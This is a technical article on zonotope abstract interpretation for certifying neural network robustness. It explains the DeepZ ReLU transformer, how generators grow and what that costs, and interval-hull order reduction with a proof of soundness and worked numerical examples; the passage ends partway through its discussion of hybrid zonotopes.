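# Zonotope order reduction in neural network verification: soundness and precision of the interval hull

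## Certified robustness and the zonotope representation

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about a trained network for every input in some set, whereas testing can only try inputs one at a time. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) notes that the most studied of these statements is robustness, the property that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. Some verifiers prove robustness by computing with whole sets of inputs at once, which they represent as zonotopes, convex shapes defined by a centre and a list of directions. The list gets longer as the set passes through the network, which slows the computation. Order reduction shortens the list by replacing the zonotope with a simpler one that contains it. The simplest way to do this is to replace part of the zonotope with its interval hull, the smallest enclosing box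 with sides parallel to the axes. The proof stays sound because the new zonotope contains the original, but the verifier gives up precision in exchange for faster computation.

### The robustness question

A classifier with K classes is a function f that turns an input x, a list of n numbers, into K scores. It predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose x belongs to class y and f predicts y. The ℓ∞ ball of radius δ around x contains every input x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. In a greyscale photograph, each pixel may become up to δ brighter or darker, independently of the others. The robustness question is whether f predicts y for every input in the ball.

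The margin against a rival class k is f_y(x′) − f_k(x′), and the network's answer remains y as long as all K − 1 margins are positive. A verifier must therefore find a positive lower bound on every margin over the ball. The certified radius of x is the largest δ for which it finds such bounds. The certified accuracy at a fixed δ is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

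Robustness cannot be certified by checking every possible perturbed image, because there are too many. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the 84 nearly white pixels in an image of a handwritten 8 may become brighter. With 64-bit numbers, this allows more than 10^1154 different images.

All of this concerns the neighbourhood of one input, so it is called local robustness. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) use the same zonotope rules in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* to study the stricter global version, which covers all pairs of inputs.

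### Carrying a set through the network

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 to analyze ordinary programs. Applied to a network, it avoids enumeration by computing a set that contains all the outputs and possibly others. The verifier first chooses a family of shapes that a computer can store and manipulate, such as boxes, and encloses the input ball in one of them. Each operation in the network has a rule, called its abstract transformer, that takes a shape and returns another containing every value the operation can produce from points in the original. After the last layer, the verifier has a shape that contains all reachable scores and usually some unreachable ones. It then computes the smallest margin in that shape and checks its sign.

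The transformer f# of an operation f is sound if f(S) ⊆ f#(S) for every shape S, where f(S) is the set of values that f produces from S and f#(S) is the transformer's result. Soundness carries over to sequences of operations. If S₁ contains f₁(S₀), then f₂(S₁) contains f₂(f₁(S₀)), and f₂#(S₁) contains both. Repeating this argument layer by layer covers the whole network, so proving each transformer sound separately is enough to prove the verifier sound.

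A sound verifier never certifies a ball that contains a misclassified input. A complete verifier certifies every ball on which the answer is constant. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) explain that complete verifiers rely on computationally demanding methods such as constraint solving and mixed-integer programming and have limited scalability, while incomplete ones scale better but sometimes fail to prove true statements. Verifiers that propagate a single zonotope are incomplete. When one of them cannot show that a margin is positive, either some input in the ball changes the answer or the computed set was too large, and the user cannot tell which from the failure alone. Precision means how little the computed set exceeds the true one.

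Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the shape used to enclose the inputs. Gehr and colleagues show this with four points in the plane: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). A function maps (x1, x2) to (2x1 − x2, x2), and the goal is to prove that the first output never falls below −2. Its smallest value on the four points is −1, so the property holds. The tightest box around the points is [0, 2] × [1, 3], but 2x1 − x2 can fall to −3 over that box, so the proof fails. Their zonotope around the same points gives a lower bound of exactly −2, so the proof succeeds. General convex polyhedra fit more tightly still but require more computation. Finding the range of a single coordinate takes one sum for a zonotope, but Albarghouthi points out that even this requires solving a linear program for a polyhedron.

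The containments above hold for real numbers, but computers round numbers. Singh and colleagues account for rounding by storing each coefficient as a small interval and rounding its ends outwards. They note that Fast-Lin, a competing verifier at the time, is not sound under floating-point arithmetic. The calculations below use exact numbers.

### The zonotope and its two exact operations

A zonotope in d dimensions is the set

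Z = { c + Gε : every entry of ε lies in [−1, 1] }

where c is a point, the centre, and G is a matrix with d rows and m columns. The columns g₁, …, g_m are the generators. The entries ε₁, …, ε_m of ε are the noise symbols, and each one controls how far a point lies along its generator. The shape can be built up one generator at a time. Starting from c, the first generator sweeps out a line segment, the second moves that segment sideways and sweeps out a parallelogram, and each further generator sweeps the existing shape along one more direction. The result is always convex and symmetric about c. Its order is m/d, the number of generators per dimension.

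A box is a zonotope whose generators each point along an axis. The ℓ∞ ball is a box, so a zonotope represents it exactly, with centre x and generator matrix δI, where I is the identity matrix. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, this zonotope has 784 generators in 784 dimensions, so its order is 1.

Affine layers, which multiply by a weight matrix W and add a bias b, lose nothing. For every value of ε,

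W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε,

so the image of Z is again a zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG. It keeps the old noise symbols, and they keep their meaning: the setting of ε that produced a point before the layer produces the image of that point after it. Convolutions are affine too, and the same rule covers them.

The other exact operation finds the smallest value of a linear expression w·x over the zonotope. Writing the expression out gives

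w·(c + Gε) = w·c + Σ_j (w·g_j) ε_j.

The noise symbols vary independently, so each term can take its own minimum. Setting ε_j to −1 where w·g_j is positive and to +1 where it is negative gives

min over Z of w·x = w·c − Σ_j |w·g_j|.

Some point of the zonotope attains this value, so the bound is the true minimum over Z. Goubault and Putot (2009) prove the same formula for the maximum, with a plus sign instead of the minus, in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*.

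Verifiers use the formula in two ways. With w equal to 1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere, it gives the lower end of a neuron's range, and the corresponding maximum gives the upper end. With w equal to 1 for the correct class, −1 for a rival and 0 elsewhere, it bounds the margin. A verifier should bound the margin directly, because bounding the two scores separately and subtracting the results would discard the zonotope's information about how the scores vary together.

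### What shared noise symbols record

Albarghouthi illustrates this with a network that computes −x and adds it to x, so the output is always 0. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic assigns [−1, 0] to −x and adds the two intervals to get [−1, 1], because the intervals don't record that one quantity is the negative of the other. In zonotope form, x is 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and −x is −0.5 − 0.5ε₁. Both use the symbol ε₁, so its coefficients cancel and the sum is exactly 0.

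Cancellation is usually partial. An example from Goubault and Putot has two quantities that share two of four symbols:

x = 20 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₃ + 3ε₄

y = 10 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄

x lies in [11, 29] and y in [6, 14]. These intervals alone give x − 2y a range of [−17, 17]. Substituting the forms for x and y gives −2ε₂ + 2ε₃ + 5ε₄, which lies in [−9, 9]. The symbol ε₁ cancels because it shifts x and 2y by the same amount. The symbol ε₄ shifts them in opposite directions, so its contributions add up, as they do in the interval calculation. How much precision a box loses compared with a zonotope thus depends on the direction being bounded, and it loses none for x or y alone.

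Noise symbols can also record a relation to quantities outside the current set. Goubault and Putot give the example of a function that returns x + 1 for non-negative x and x − 1 otherwise, on inputs in [−1, 1]. One zonotope for the pair of input x and output y is x = ε₁, y = ε₁ + η₁, where η₁ is a new symbol. Another fits the possible pairs more tightly but uses only new symbols, so it loses the relation to ε₁. If the program then subtracts its original input ε₁ from y, the looser zonotope gives the correct range [−1, 1], while the tighter one gives [−3, 3]. This loss matters little in a plain feed-forward network, where later layers depend only on the current layer's values, but it matters when a skip connection adds an earlier layer's values back in.

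### The ReLU transformer

The remaining operation is the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Before the ReLU, a neuron has the form z = a + Σ_j a_j ε_j, and its range [l, u] follows from the formula above: l = a − Σ_j |a_j| and u = a + Σ_j |a_j|. If l ≥ 0, the transformer leaves the form unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it sets the centre and all coefficients to 0. Neurons in these two cases are called stable, and the result for them is exact. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, and a zonotope cannot generally represent its output exactly, because the ReLU is not linear over [l, u] and the zonotope form is linear in the noise symbols.

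Gehr and colleagues handled unstable neurons by cutting the zonotope at z = 0, treating the two parts separately and enclosing both results in a new zonotope. The cut pieces are generally not zonotopes, so the cutting step adds points even before the results are joined. Singh and colleagues judged the joining step both computationally demanding and imprecise. Their verifier, DeepZ, replaces the procedure with a formula for each neuron.

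The formula approximates ReLU(z) by a straight line λz and bounds the error. Take any slope λ between 0 and 1 and look at the difference ReLU(z) − λz over the range [l, u]. For negative z it equals −λz, which falls from −λl at the left end to 0 at z = 0. For positive z it equals (1 − λ)z, which rises from 0 to (1 − λ)u at the right end. The difference therefore lies between 0 and the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. A steeper line increases the first of these numbers and decreases the second, so the error band is narrowest where they are equal:

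−λl = (1 − λ)u, and hence λ = u/(u − l).

With this slope the error lies in [0, −λl]. That interval has midpoint μ = −λl/2 and half-width μ as well. So for every z in the range there is a value of a new noise symbol ε_new in [−1, 1] for which

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μ ε_new.

In the zonotope, the neuron's centre changes from a to λa + μ, its old coefficients are multiplied by λ, and G gains one column, with μ in this neuron's row and 0 in all others. Because the old noise symbols keep their values, the rule is sound for all neurons of a layer together, with a new symbol for each unstable one. The number of generators therefore grows by one for every unstable neuron. Updating one neuron takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols.

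In the plane of z against ReLU(z), the formula describes a parallelogram of width u − l and height 2μ, with area −ul. Singh and colleagues prove that no zonotope rule that changes only this neuron's form gives a smaller area. Setting λ = 0 gives the box rule, a horizontal band that returns the interval [0, u] and has the larger area u(u − l). The parallelogram does not fit inside this rectangle, because its lower edge falls to λl at the left end, which is below zero and so includes values that ReLU never produces. Area in this plane is only a proxy for the quality of the margin bound several layers later. Singh and colleagues mention a transformer that would minimise the volume of the full zonotope, but reject it because it takes too much computation and does not work neuron by neuron. Albarghouthi considers it hard to predict which transformers will do well in practice.

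### A network with two inputs

The following network is small enough to work through completely. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin. The hidden layer computes

z1 = 3 + x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

and the margin of the correct class against its only rival is ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 0.5.

The range of z1 is [1, 5], so its ReLU leaves it unchanged, and finding the true minimum of the margin takes two cases. Where x1 ≥ x2, the margin is 3 + x1 + x2 − (x1 − x2) + 0.5 = 3.5 + 2x2, which has a minimum of 1.5 at x2 = −1. Where x1 < x2, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is 3.5 + x1 + x2, which stays above 1.5. The minimum margin on the ball is therefore 1.5, so the network is robust there.

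For the zonotope, set x1 = ε₁ and x2 = ε₂. The affine layer gives z1 = 3 + ε₁ + ε₂ and z2 = ε₁ − ε₂, both exact. The first neuron is stable. The second is unstable with l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 2/4 = 0.5 and μ = −0.5 · (−2)/2 = 0.5. The outputs after the ReLU are

h1 = 3 + ε₁ + ε₂

h2 = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃

with centre (3, 0.5) and generators (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (0, 0.5). The order has risen from 1 to 1.5. The margin is w·h + 0.5 with w = (1, −1). At the centre it equals 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. The products of w with the generators are 0.5, 1.5 and −0.5, and their absolute values add up to 2.5. The lower bound is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is positive, and the zonotope certifies the ball.

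The box abstraction bounds h1 by [1, 5] and h2 by [0, 2]. The smallest margin these bounds allow is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, which is negative, so they do not prove robustness.

| | True range | Zonotope | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | [1, 5] | [1, 5] | [1, 5] |
| h2 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Margin | [1.5, 5.5] | [0.5, 5.5] | [−0.5, 5.5] |

The boxes fail even though they give the exact range of each hidden neuron, which for h2 is tighter than the zonotope's range. Their worst case combines h1 = 1 with h2 = 2. No input produces both values, because h1 = 1 occurs only at x1 = x2 = −1 and h2 = 2 occurs only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. The zonotope excludes this combination because ε₁ and ε₂ appear in the affine forms of both neurons.

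The zonotope's own shortfall, from 1.5 to 0.5, comes entirely from the ReLU approximation. The zonotope's worst case is ε₁ = ε₂ = −1 with ε₃ = 1, which is the point h = (1, 1). There, z2 = 0 and the second neuron's true output is 0, but the parallelogram reaches up to 2μ = 1.

The same calculation for inputs in [−r, r] shows how precision affects the certified radius. For r up to 1.5, the first neuron stays stable and the minimum margin is 3.5 − 2r. The zonotope bound is 3.5 − 3r and the box bound is 3.5 − 4r. Boxes therefore certify every radius below 0.875 and the zonotope every radius below about 1.17. The network is robust for every radius below 1.75, so a low certified radius can reflect an imprecise verifier as well as a fragile network.

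### Where the representation came from

Zonotope verifiers use affine arithmetic, a numerical method from the 1990s designed to improve on plain intervals. It writes each uncertain quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols. Goubault and Putot turned it into an abstract domain for numerical programs, and by 2009 an early version was implemented in FLUCTUAT, an industrial-size program analyser, and in the open-source library APRON. Albarghouthi also credits Girard, who used zonotopes in 2005 to analyse hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. AI2 applied the domain to neural networks in 2018, using APRON's implementation, and DeepZ followed the same year with the ReLU rule derived above.

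## Why the number of generators grows

A zonotope that represents an ℓ∞ ball begins with one generator for each input that may change. The number it gains after that depends on the network's operations, and the total largely determines how much time and memory the verifier needs.

### The count for each operation

Affine layers add no generators, because WG has as many columns as G. They can still change the order. For example, an affine layer with 100 neurons raises the order of a 28 × 28 image's 784-generator zonotope from 1 to 7.84, even though the verifier computes this step without approximation.

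A ReLU layer adds one generator for each unstable neuron, so the number of generators depends on the input region as well as the network. In an example from Athavale and colleagues, two hidden neurons compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 for inputs in [0, 1]. Only the difference is unstable, so the zonotope goes from two generators to three. If the inputs ranged over [−1, 1], both neurons would be unstable and the zonotope would have four generators after the layer. Larger perturbations generally make more neurons unstable, as does imprecision in earlier layers, which widens the computed ranges.

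ReLU has stable cases because its graph consists of two straight pieces. A sigmoid curves everywhere, so a sigmoid neuron adds a generator whenever its input varies.

Multiplying two uncertain quantities also takes the verifier outside the zonotope form. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verifier that supports zonotopes, groups multiplication and division with activation functions as operations that need an approximation. Writing out the product shows why:

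(a + Σ_i a_i ε_i)(b + Σ_j b_j ε_j) = ab + Σ_i (a b_i + b a_i) ε_i + Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j ε_i ε_j

When a verifier multiplies a₀ + Σ_i a_i ε_i by b₀ + Σ_j b_j ε_j, a zonotope can represent every term of the product exactly except the double sum Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j ε_i ε_j. The absolute value of this sum is at most R = (Σ_i |a_i|)(Σ_j |b_j|), so the verifier can replace it with R ε_new, which adds one generator. For example, (2 + ε₁)(3 + ε₂) equals 6 + 3ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₁ε₂, which becomes 6 + 3ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₃. The lower bound is then 0, while the smallest true product is 1 × 2 = 2. Giving every pair of symbols its own generator would keep more information, but 1,000 symbols form about half a million pairs.

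Unlike a stable ReLU, a product of two varying factors always adds a generator, because the double sum never vanishes. Attention layers in transformers multiply uncertain matrices by each other, so they add a generator for every entry of the result.

Loops repeat these additions. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, verify networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. The original input enters every pass through the same noise symbols, so it contributes generators only once, but unstable neurons add new ones on each pass. With n inputs and p neurons in the repeated layer, the zonotope can have n + Lp generators after L passes, and L is not known in advance.

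### Time

Müller and colleagues show that carrying a set through L iterations on p numbers takes O(Lp²) computation for boxes, O(L²p³) for zonotopes that keep all their generators, and O(Lp³) for zonotopes of constant size. The same reasoning applies to a feed-forward network with L layers of p neurons.

To carry a box through an affine layer, the verifier multiplies the p × p weight matrix by the box's centre, and the matrix of the weights' absolute values by the vector of half-widths. Each product takes p² multiplications per layer, or Lp² over L layers.

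To pass a zonotope through a layer, the verifier multiplies the weight matrix by every column of G. Each column takes p² multiplications, so p columns take p³. If the input has p generators and every ReLU is unstable, G has kp columns when it reaches layer k, and that layer takes kp³ multiplications. The total over L layers is p³(1 + 2 + … + L) = p³L(L + 1)/2, which is O(L²p³). If G is kept at p columns, the total is Lp³.

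The following counts are for ten layers of 1,000 neurons, with every ReLU unstable:

| Set description | Cost | Multiplications in the affine layers |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | O(Lp²) | 20 million |
| Zonotopes, constant size | O(Lp³) | 10 billion |
| Zonotopes, all generators kept | O(L²p³) | 55 billion |

Order reduction cuts the computation by a factor of 5.5 here, and by (L + 1)/2 in general. The saving is modest for a shallow network, but over 100 passes of a loop the factor would be about 50. In either case the reduced zonotope still takes far more computation than a box, because the verifier has to multiply about p columns instead of two.

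The reduction step also takes time. Müller and colleagues express the old generators in a new set of p directions, which they report takes O(p²(p + k)) time for k old generators. When k is a small multiple of p, this is O(p³), the same complexity as one affine layer. An interval hull is faster to compute. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, give O(nq) time for n dimensions and q generators, since the verifier only has to add up the absolute values in each row of G.

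Real networks have layers of different widths and some stable neurons, so the number of generators need not be proportional to the number of layers. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a more flexible bound on computation, O(n_max² q κ), where κ is the number of layers, n_max the width of the widest layer and q the number of generators. With n_max = p, κ = L and q = Lp, this bound is again L²p³. If only a tenth of the neurons are unstable, q falls to about Lp/10. The bound overestimates the computation for convolutions, because each output neuron depends on a small patch of the previous layer and most entries of W are zero.

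Switching to another precise representation does not necessarily avoid the growth in computation. Methods that bound each neuron by linear expressions are typically more precise than zonotopes, and Müller and colleagues give the same O(L²p³) complexity for them.

### Memory

The generator matrix has one row per neuron in the current layer and one column per generator. At 4 bytes per number, the matrix takes up 4 × neurons × generators bytes. The two estimates below use illustrative sizes and assume that the verifier stores every entry, including zeros.

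The first network has 784 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 neurons, half of them unstable. The zonotope starts with 784 generators and gains 500 in each layer:

784 + 10 × 500 = 5,784 generators

1,000 × 5,784 × 4 bytes ≈ 23 MB

The affine layers take about 30 billion multiplications, roughly as many as running the network on 3,000 images. A current graphics processor can do this in a fraction of a second. Memory is even less of a constraint. A matrix with 1,000 rows and two million columns would fit in 8 GB, and a network of this kind would need about 4,000 layers to produce two million generators.

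The other network classifies colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, which have 3,072 input values. Suppose 30,000 neurons have been unstable so far and the zonotope has reached a convolutional layer with 65,536 activations, or 64 channels of 32 × 32:

3,072 + 30,000 = 33,072 generators

65,536 × 33,072 × 4 bytes ≈ 8.7 GB

An affine layer needs memory for both the old matrix and the new one, so peak memory use can be about twice as high. Using 64-bit numbers doubles the size of each matrix, and so does storing each coefficient as an interval, as DeepZ does. With both, a single matrix takes about 35 GB.

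The large matrix has an order of only about 0.5, because the layer has about twice as many neurons as the zonotope has generators. Replacing the zonotope with its interval hull would nearly double the number of generators, to 65,536, one for each activation. The hull takes little space at first, since the verifier can store it as a list of 65,536 half-widths. But the next affine layer mixes the coordinates, so Müller and colleagues, who store part of each set as such a list, turn it back into ordinary generators before every affine map. After a convolution these generators have few non-zero entries, but they take up little memory only if the verifier uses a sparse format.

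Reduction by interval hull therefore works better at narrow layers. If a later convolution shrinks the image to 8,192 activations, the same 33,072 generators take 1.1 GB and give the zonotope an order of about 4. The interval hull has 8,192 generators, which take 0.27 GB even when stored as a dense matrix, and each later affine layer has a quarter as many columns to process.

### When reduction is worth its loss of precision

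Small feed-forward networks can be verified without order reduction, and so can larger ones in which most neurons are stable. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) tested a zonotope verifier on eight benchmarks from the 2024 neural network verification competition. The algorithm they describe has no order-reduction step. They ran it on a laptop whose graphics processor has 8 GB of memory, compared with 24 GB in the competition's servers. It solved 99.5% of the aircraft collision avoidance problems. On the two image benchmarks, it solved 97% of metaroom and 81.1% of cora, where the best competing tool solved 87.8%.

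"Solved" covers both proofs and counterexamples. Only 18 of the 146 problems solved on cora were proofs, while the best tool found 24 proofs. The result is therefore better evidence that the computation fits on a laptop than that zonotopes are precise enough for that benchmark. It also doesn't establish an upper limit on network size.

Memory matters more when a verifier works on many problems at once. Koller and colleagues divide difficult input sets into smaller ones and process up to 1,024 of them together. On the collision-avoidance networks, this cut the longest verification time to 6.9 seconds, from 40.1 seconds when an ordinary processor handled one set at a time. A batch of 1,024 matrices from the ten-layer illustration would take about 24 GB, so an 8 GB card could hold fewer than 350. Reduction could make room for larger batches, but the looser bounds might force the verifier to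 divide the sets further.

Their method also gives a reason to keep the original generators. If the computed output set contains unsafe values, the verifier uses the input's noise symbols, which are still present at the output, to find which inputs could have produced those values, and discards the rest of the input set. This reduced the number of subproblems by 59.6% on the collision-avoidance benchmark and by 65.3% on one for sentence classification. An interval hull that replaced the input's generators would introduce new symbols, and the verifier could no longer use them to trace unsafe values back to inputs.

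The case for reduction is stronger for large convolutional networks. Albarghouthi reports that abstraction-based verifiers had scaled to networks with up to a million neurons and more than thirty layers. If a tenth of the neurons in a million-neuron network were unstable, the zonotope would have more than 100,000 generators, and storing them for a layer of 65,536 activations would take over 26 GB. Albarghouthi describes heuristically removing some generators as the practical way to keep zonotope verification fast, with a loss of precision.

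Some methods save memory without losing precision, and they are worth trying first. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents Neuton, a program that turns mathematical descriptions of verifiers into executable code. The matrices in these verifiers contain large empty blocks, and Neuton stores only the occupied ones. Without this format and some related optimisations, the code was 30 times slower on average, and many runs crashed or timed out. That average covers several kinds of verifier, so the gain for zonotopes alone may differ. A verifier can also process the columns of G in groups, because an affine layer treats each column separately. It only has to add up the absolute values across all groups before it applies the ReLU. This gives the same bounds in less working memory but does not reduce the number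 of multiplications.

Attention and unbounded iteration make reduction hard to avoid. For a 100-word sentence, one table of attention scores has 10,000 entries, and enclosing them adds 10,000 generators. This is more than the ten-layer illustration accumulates in total, and a transformer computes many such tables. In a loop, memory and time per pass keep rising until the computation converges. The verifier must also check whether one set contains the next, which gets harder as generators accumulate. Müller and colleagues therefore reduce the set regularly.

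Reduction can save fewer generators than it first appears to. If it widens the computed ranges in later layers, some neurons that were stable become unstable, and each of them adds a generator.

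## Interval-hull reduction and the proof that it is sound

The interval-hull method reduces a zonotope's order by keeping some generators unchanged and replacing the rest with a box. The choice of generators to keep affects precision but not soundness.

### The algorithm

Suppose a zonotope has centre c and m generators in n dimensions, and the verifier wants to reduce it to order ρ, which must be at least 1. The method has four steps:

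1. Give each generator g a score. A common choice is ‖g‖₁ − ‖g‖∞, the sum of the absolute values of its entries minus the largest of them.
2. Keep the (ρ − 1)n generators with the highest scores. Let q be the number of generators left over.
3. For each coordinate i, add up the absolute values of the i-th entries of those q generators. The n sums form a vector δ.
4. Return the zonotope with centre c whose generators are the kept ones and the n columns of diag(δ), the matrix with δ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

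The result has (ρ − 1)n + n = ρn generators, as required. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, call this procedure the box method and credit the interval hull to Kühn's 1998 work. The score comes from Girard's 2005 work on hybrid systems; Combastel had used the Euclidean length ‖g‖₂ in 2003.

Girard's score is 0 for a generator that points along an axis. The segment it generates is already a box, so replacing it with its hull loses no precision. The generator (1, 1) scores 1, and its hull is a square whose diagonal is the original segment. Combastel's score can lead to a different choice of generator. Given (3, 0) and (1, 1), Girard's rule replaces (3, 0) first, with no loss, while Combastel's replaces (1, 1) first because it is shorter.

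Generators that a ReLU layer has just added each have a single non-zero entry, so they also score 0. A verifier that reduces right after the ReLU can put all of them into the box without losing precision. After the next affine layer, they are generally no longer parallel to the axes, and replacing them loses precision.

Neither score depends on the margin that the verifier later bounds. In the earlier two-input network, the zonotope after the ReLU has generators (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (0, 0.5). The two longer ones tie under both scores. If the box replaces (0, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), then δ = (1, 1) and the lower bound on the margin remains 0.5. If it replaces (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), δ is again (1, 1), but the bound falls to −0.5 and the proof fails. The tied generators have the same absolute values, so a score based only on those values cannot separate them.

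### Why the reduced zonotope contains the original

Let K be the set of kept generators, and take any point x of the original zonotope. Some setting of the noise symbols produces it:

x = c + Σ_{j in K} g_j ε_j + r, where r = Σ_{j not in K} g_j ε_j.

Every ε_j lies in [−1, 1], so the i-th coordinate of r satisfies

|r_i| ≤ Σ_{j not in K} |g_ij| = δ_i.

If δ_i > 0, set η_i = r_i/δ_i, which lies in [−1, 1]. If δ_i = 0, then r_i = 0 and η_i = 0 will do. With these values r = diag(δ)η, and hence

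x = c + Σ_{j in K} g_j ε_j + diag(δ)η.

This is a point of the reduced zonotope, which completes the proof.

The proof does not use the scores, so a verifier that picked generators at random would also be sound. No half-width δ_i can be made smaller, because setting each ε_j to the sign of g_ij makes r_i equal to δ_i. The soundness proof also shows that a hull in rotated coordinates contains the original.

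The proof also leaves every kept noise symbol at its original value, so other quantities in the network that depend on those symbols keep their relation to x after the reduction.

### Why soundness survives the rest of the network

Reduction changes the description of a set but not the network's values, so it is a sound abstract transformer for the identity function. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) defines an order-reduction operator R this way, requiring only that R(Z) contain Z.

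Let S_k be the exact set of values the network can produce after k operations, and let Z_k be the verifier's zonotope at that point. Let f be the next operation and f# any sound transformer for it. If S_k ⊆ Z_k, then

S_{k+1} = f(S_k) ⊆ f(Z_k) ⊆ f#(Z_k) ⊆ R(f#(Z_k)) = Z_{k+1}.

The first two inclusions follow from the earlier argument for chaining sound transformers, and the last is the containment just proved. If the verifier doesn't reduce at this step, it sets Z_{k+1} = f#(Z_k) and the last inclusion is not needed. The initial zonotope contains the input ball, so by induction every Z_k contains S_k and the certificates are valid, however often the verifier reduces the zonotope.

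The argument shows that each computed set contains the true one. It does not show that the set computed with reduction contains the set computed without reduction, and this can fail. Suppose reduction in an earlier layer widens a neuron's computed range from [−1, 1] to [−1, 3]. For the original range, the DeepZ rule gives a slope of 1/2 and allows outputs between 0.5 and 1 when the neuron's input is 1. For the wider range, the slope is 3/4 and the allowed outputs at the same input lie between 0.75 and 1.5. Both intervals contain the true output, 1, but the second excludes 0.5, which the first allows. Müller and colleagues note that abstract transformers need not be monotonic, meaning that a larger input set need not give a larger result. In principle, reduction could therefore improve a later bound, although it discards information and should usually make bounds worse.

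A repeated calculation can be sound at every step and still not reach a fixed point. Zhu and colleagues study linear regression on uncertain data by running gradient descent on a zonotope that represents the model's possible parameters, applying order reduction at each step. In one of their examples, the zonotope kept growing even though a bounded zonotope containing all the optimal parameters existed. They had to design a special reduction operator to guarantee a fixed point. This problem does not arise in a feed-forward network because it has a fixed number of layers.

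### The new noise symbols must be fresh

The symbols η₁, …, η_n must not appear anywhere else in the calculation. The containment proof sets η_i to r_i/δ_i, and a symbol that already controls something else may not be free to take that value.

For example, take two quantities and a margin:

x = ε₁

z = ε₂ + ε₃

margin = x − z + 2

The margin falls to −1 when ε₁ = −1 and ε₂ = ε₃ = 1, so the property is false. Reduction keeps the generator of ε₁ and replaces the other two, which gives z = 2η. With a fresh η, the lower bound is −1 − 2 + 2 = −1, and the verifier correctly does not certify the property. If a programming error reuses ε₁ as η, the margin becomes ε₁ − 2ε₁ + 2 = 2 − ε₁, with lower bound 1, and the verifier wrongly certifies the property.

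Reusing the name of a symbol that the reduction has removed is also unsafe if the symbol still appears elsewhere. Suppose a skip connection has stored s = ε₂, and a later layer computes z − 2s. The true value is ε₃ − ε₂, which ranges over [−2, 2]. With a fresh symbol η, the verifier computes 2η − 2ε₂, whose range of [−4, 4] is loose but sound. If the verifier names the new symbol ε₂ instead, the terms cancel and it computes exactly 0.

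Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, avoid such errors by storing an integer identifier with each column of the generator matrix. Every new symbol gets a unique identifier. Their verifier analyses physical systems controlled by neural networks, where the same symbols connect the controller's output to the system's state over many time steps.

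A program that only appends columns to a single matrix gets fresh symbols automatically. Errors can arise when it adds two matrices, as at the end of a skip connection. If it has reduced only one branch, the fifth column of one matrix may stand for a different symbol from the fifth column of the other. Adding the matrices entry by entry would then merge two independent symbols into one.

### How many columns the step saves

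The method removes q columns and adds n, so it saves q − n. The ten-layer example in the previous section ended with 5,784 generators in a layer of 1,000 neurons. Reducing that zonotope to order 2 means replacing 4,784 generators, which saves 3,784 columns. Replacing only 1,000 generators would save nothing and would still discard correlations.

If the zonotope has no more generators than dimensions, q cannot exceed n and the step cannot reduce the number of generators. In the wide convolutional layer from the same section, a full hull nearly doubles the number of generators, and a partial hull increases it further. Replacing half of the 33,072 generators would leave 16,536 and add as many as 65,536, for a total of up to 82,072. The verifier can omit the columns for entries of δ that are 0, which lowers the count slightly. An entry can be 0, for instance, because the ReLU has set that neuron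 to 0 over the whole input region.

### Storing the box as a vector

All but one of the entries in each column of diag(δ) are 0, so the verifier can avoid most of this cost by storing only the diagonal. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, represent a set by a centre c, a vector b of non-negative half-widths and a matrix E of ordinary generators:

{ c + diag(b)β + Eε : every entry of β and ε lies in [−1, 1] }.

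They call this a hybrid zonotope. The format goes back to Goubault and Putot in 2008, and DiffAI, a system for training robust networks, adopted it in 2018. The set is a box when E is empty and an ordinary zonotope when b = 0. *PaRoT* (2020), which describes another framework for robust training, also treats both as special cases.

In this format, the verifier reduces a zonotope by deleting q columns from E and adding their absolute values to b. This adds no new columns, so E ends up with q fewer. Mirman and colleagues use a step of this kind that keeps a fixed number of columns, those with the largest sum of absolute values, ‖g‖₁. Unlike Girard's score, this ranking may keep a long generator that lies along an axis.

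The vector also includes the errors from the ReLU. For an unstable neuron, Müller and colleagues multiply the neuron's row of generator coefficients by the slope λ and change its half-width from b_i to λb_i + μ. An ordinary zonotope would gain a column for the new error. Merging the two errors loses no precision within the layer, because both affect only this neuron.

The next affine layer, with weight matrix W, maps the box part to W·diag(b)β. This set is generally not a box, and the verifier can represent it in two ways.

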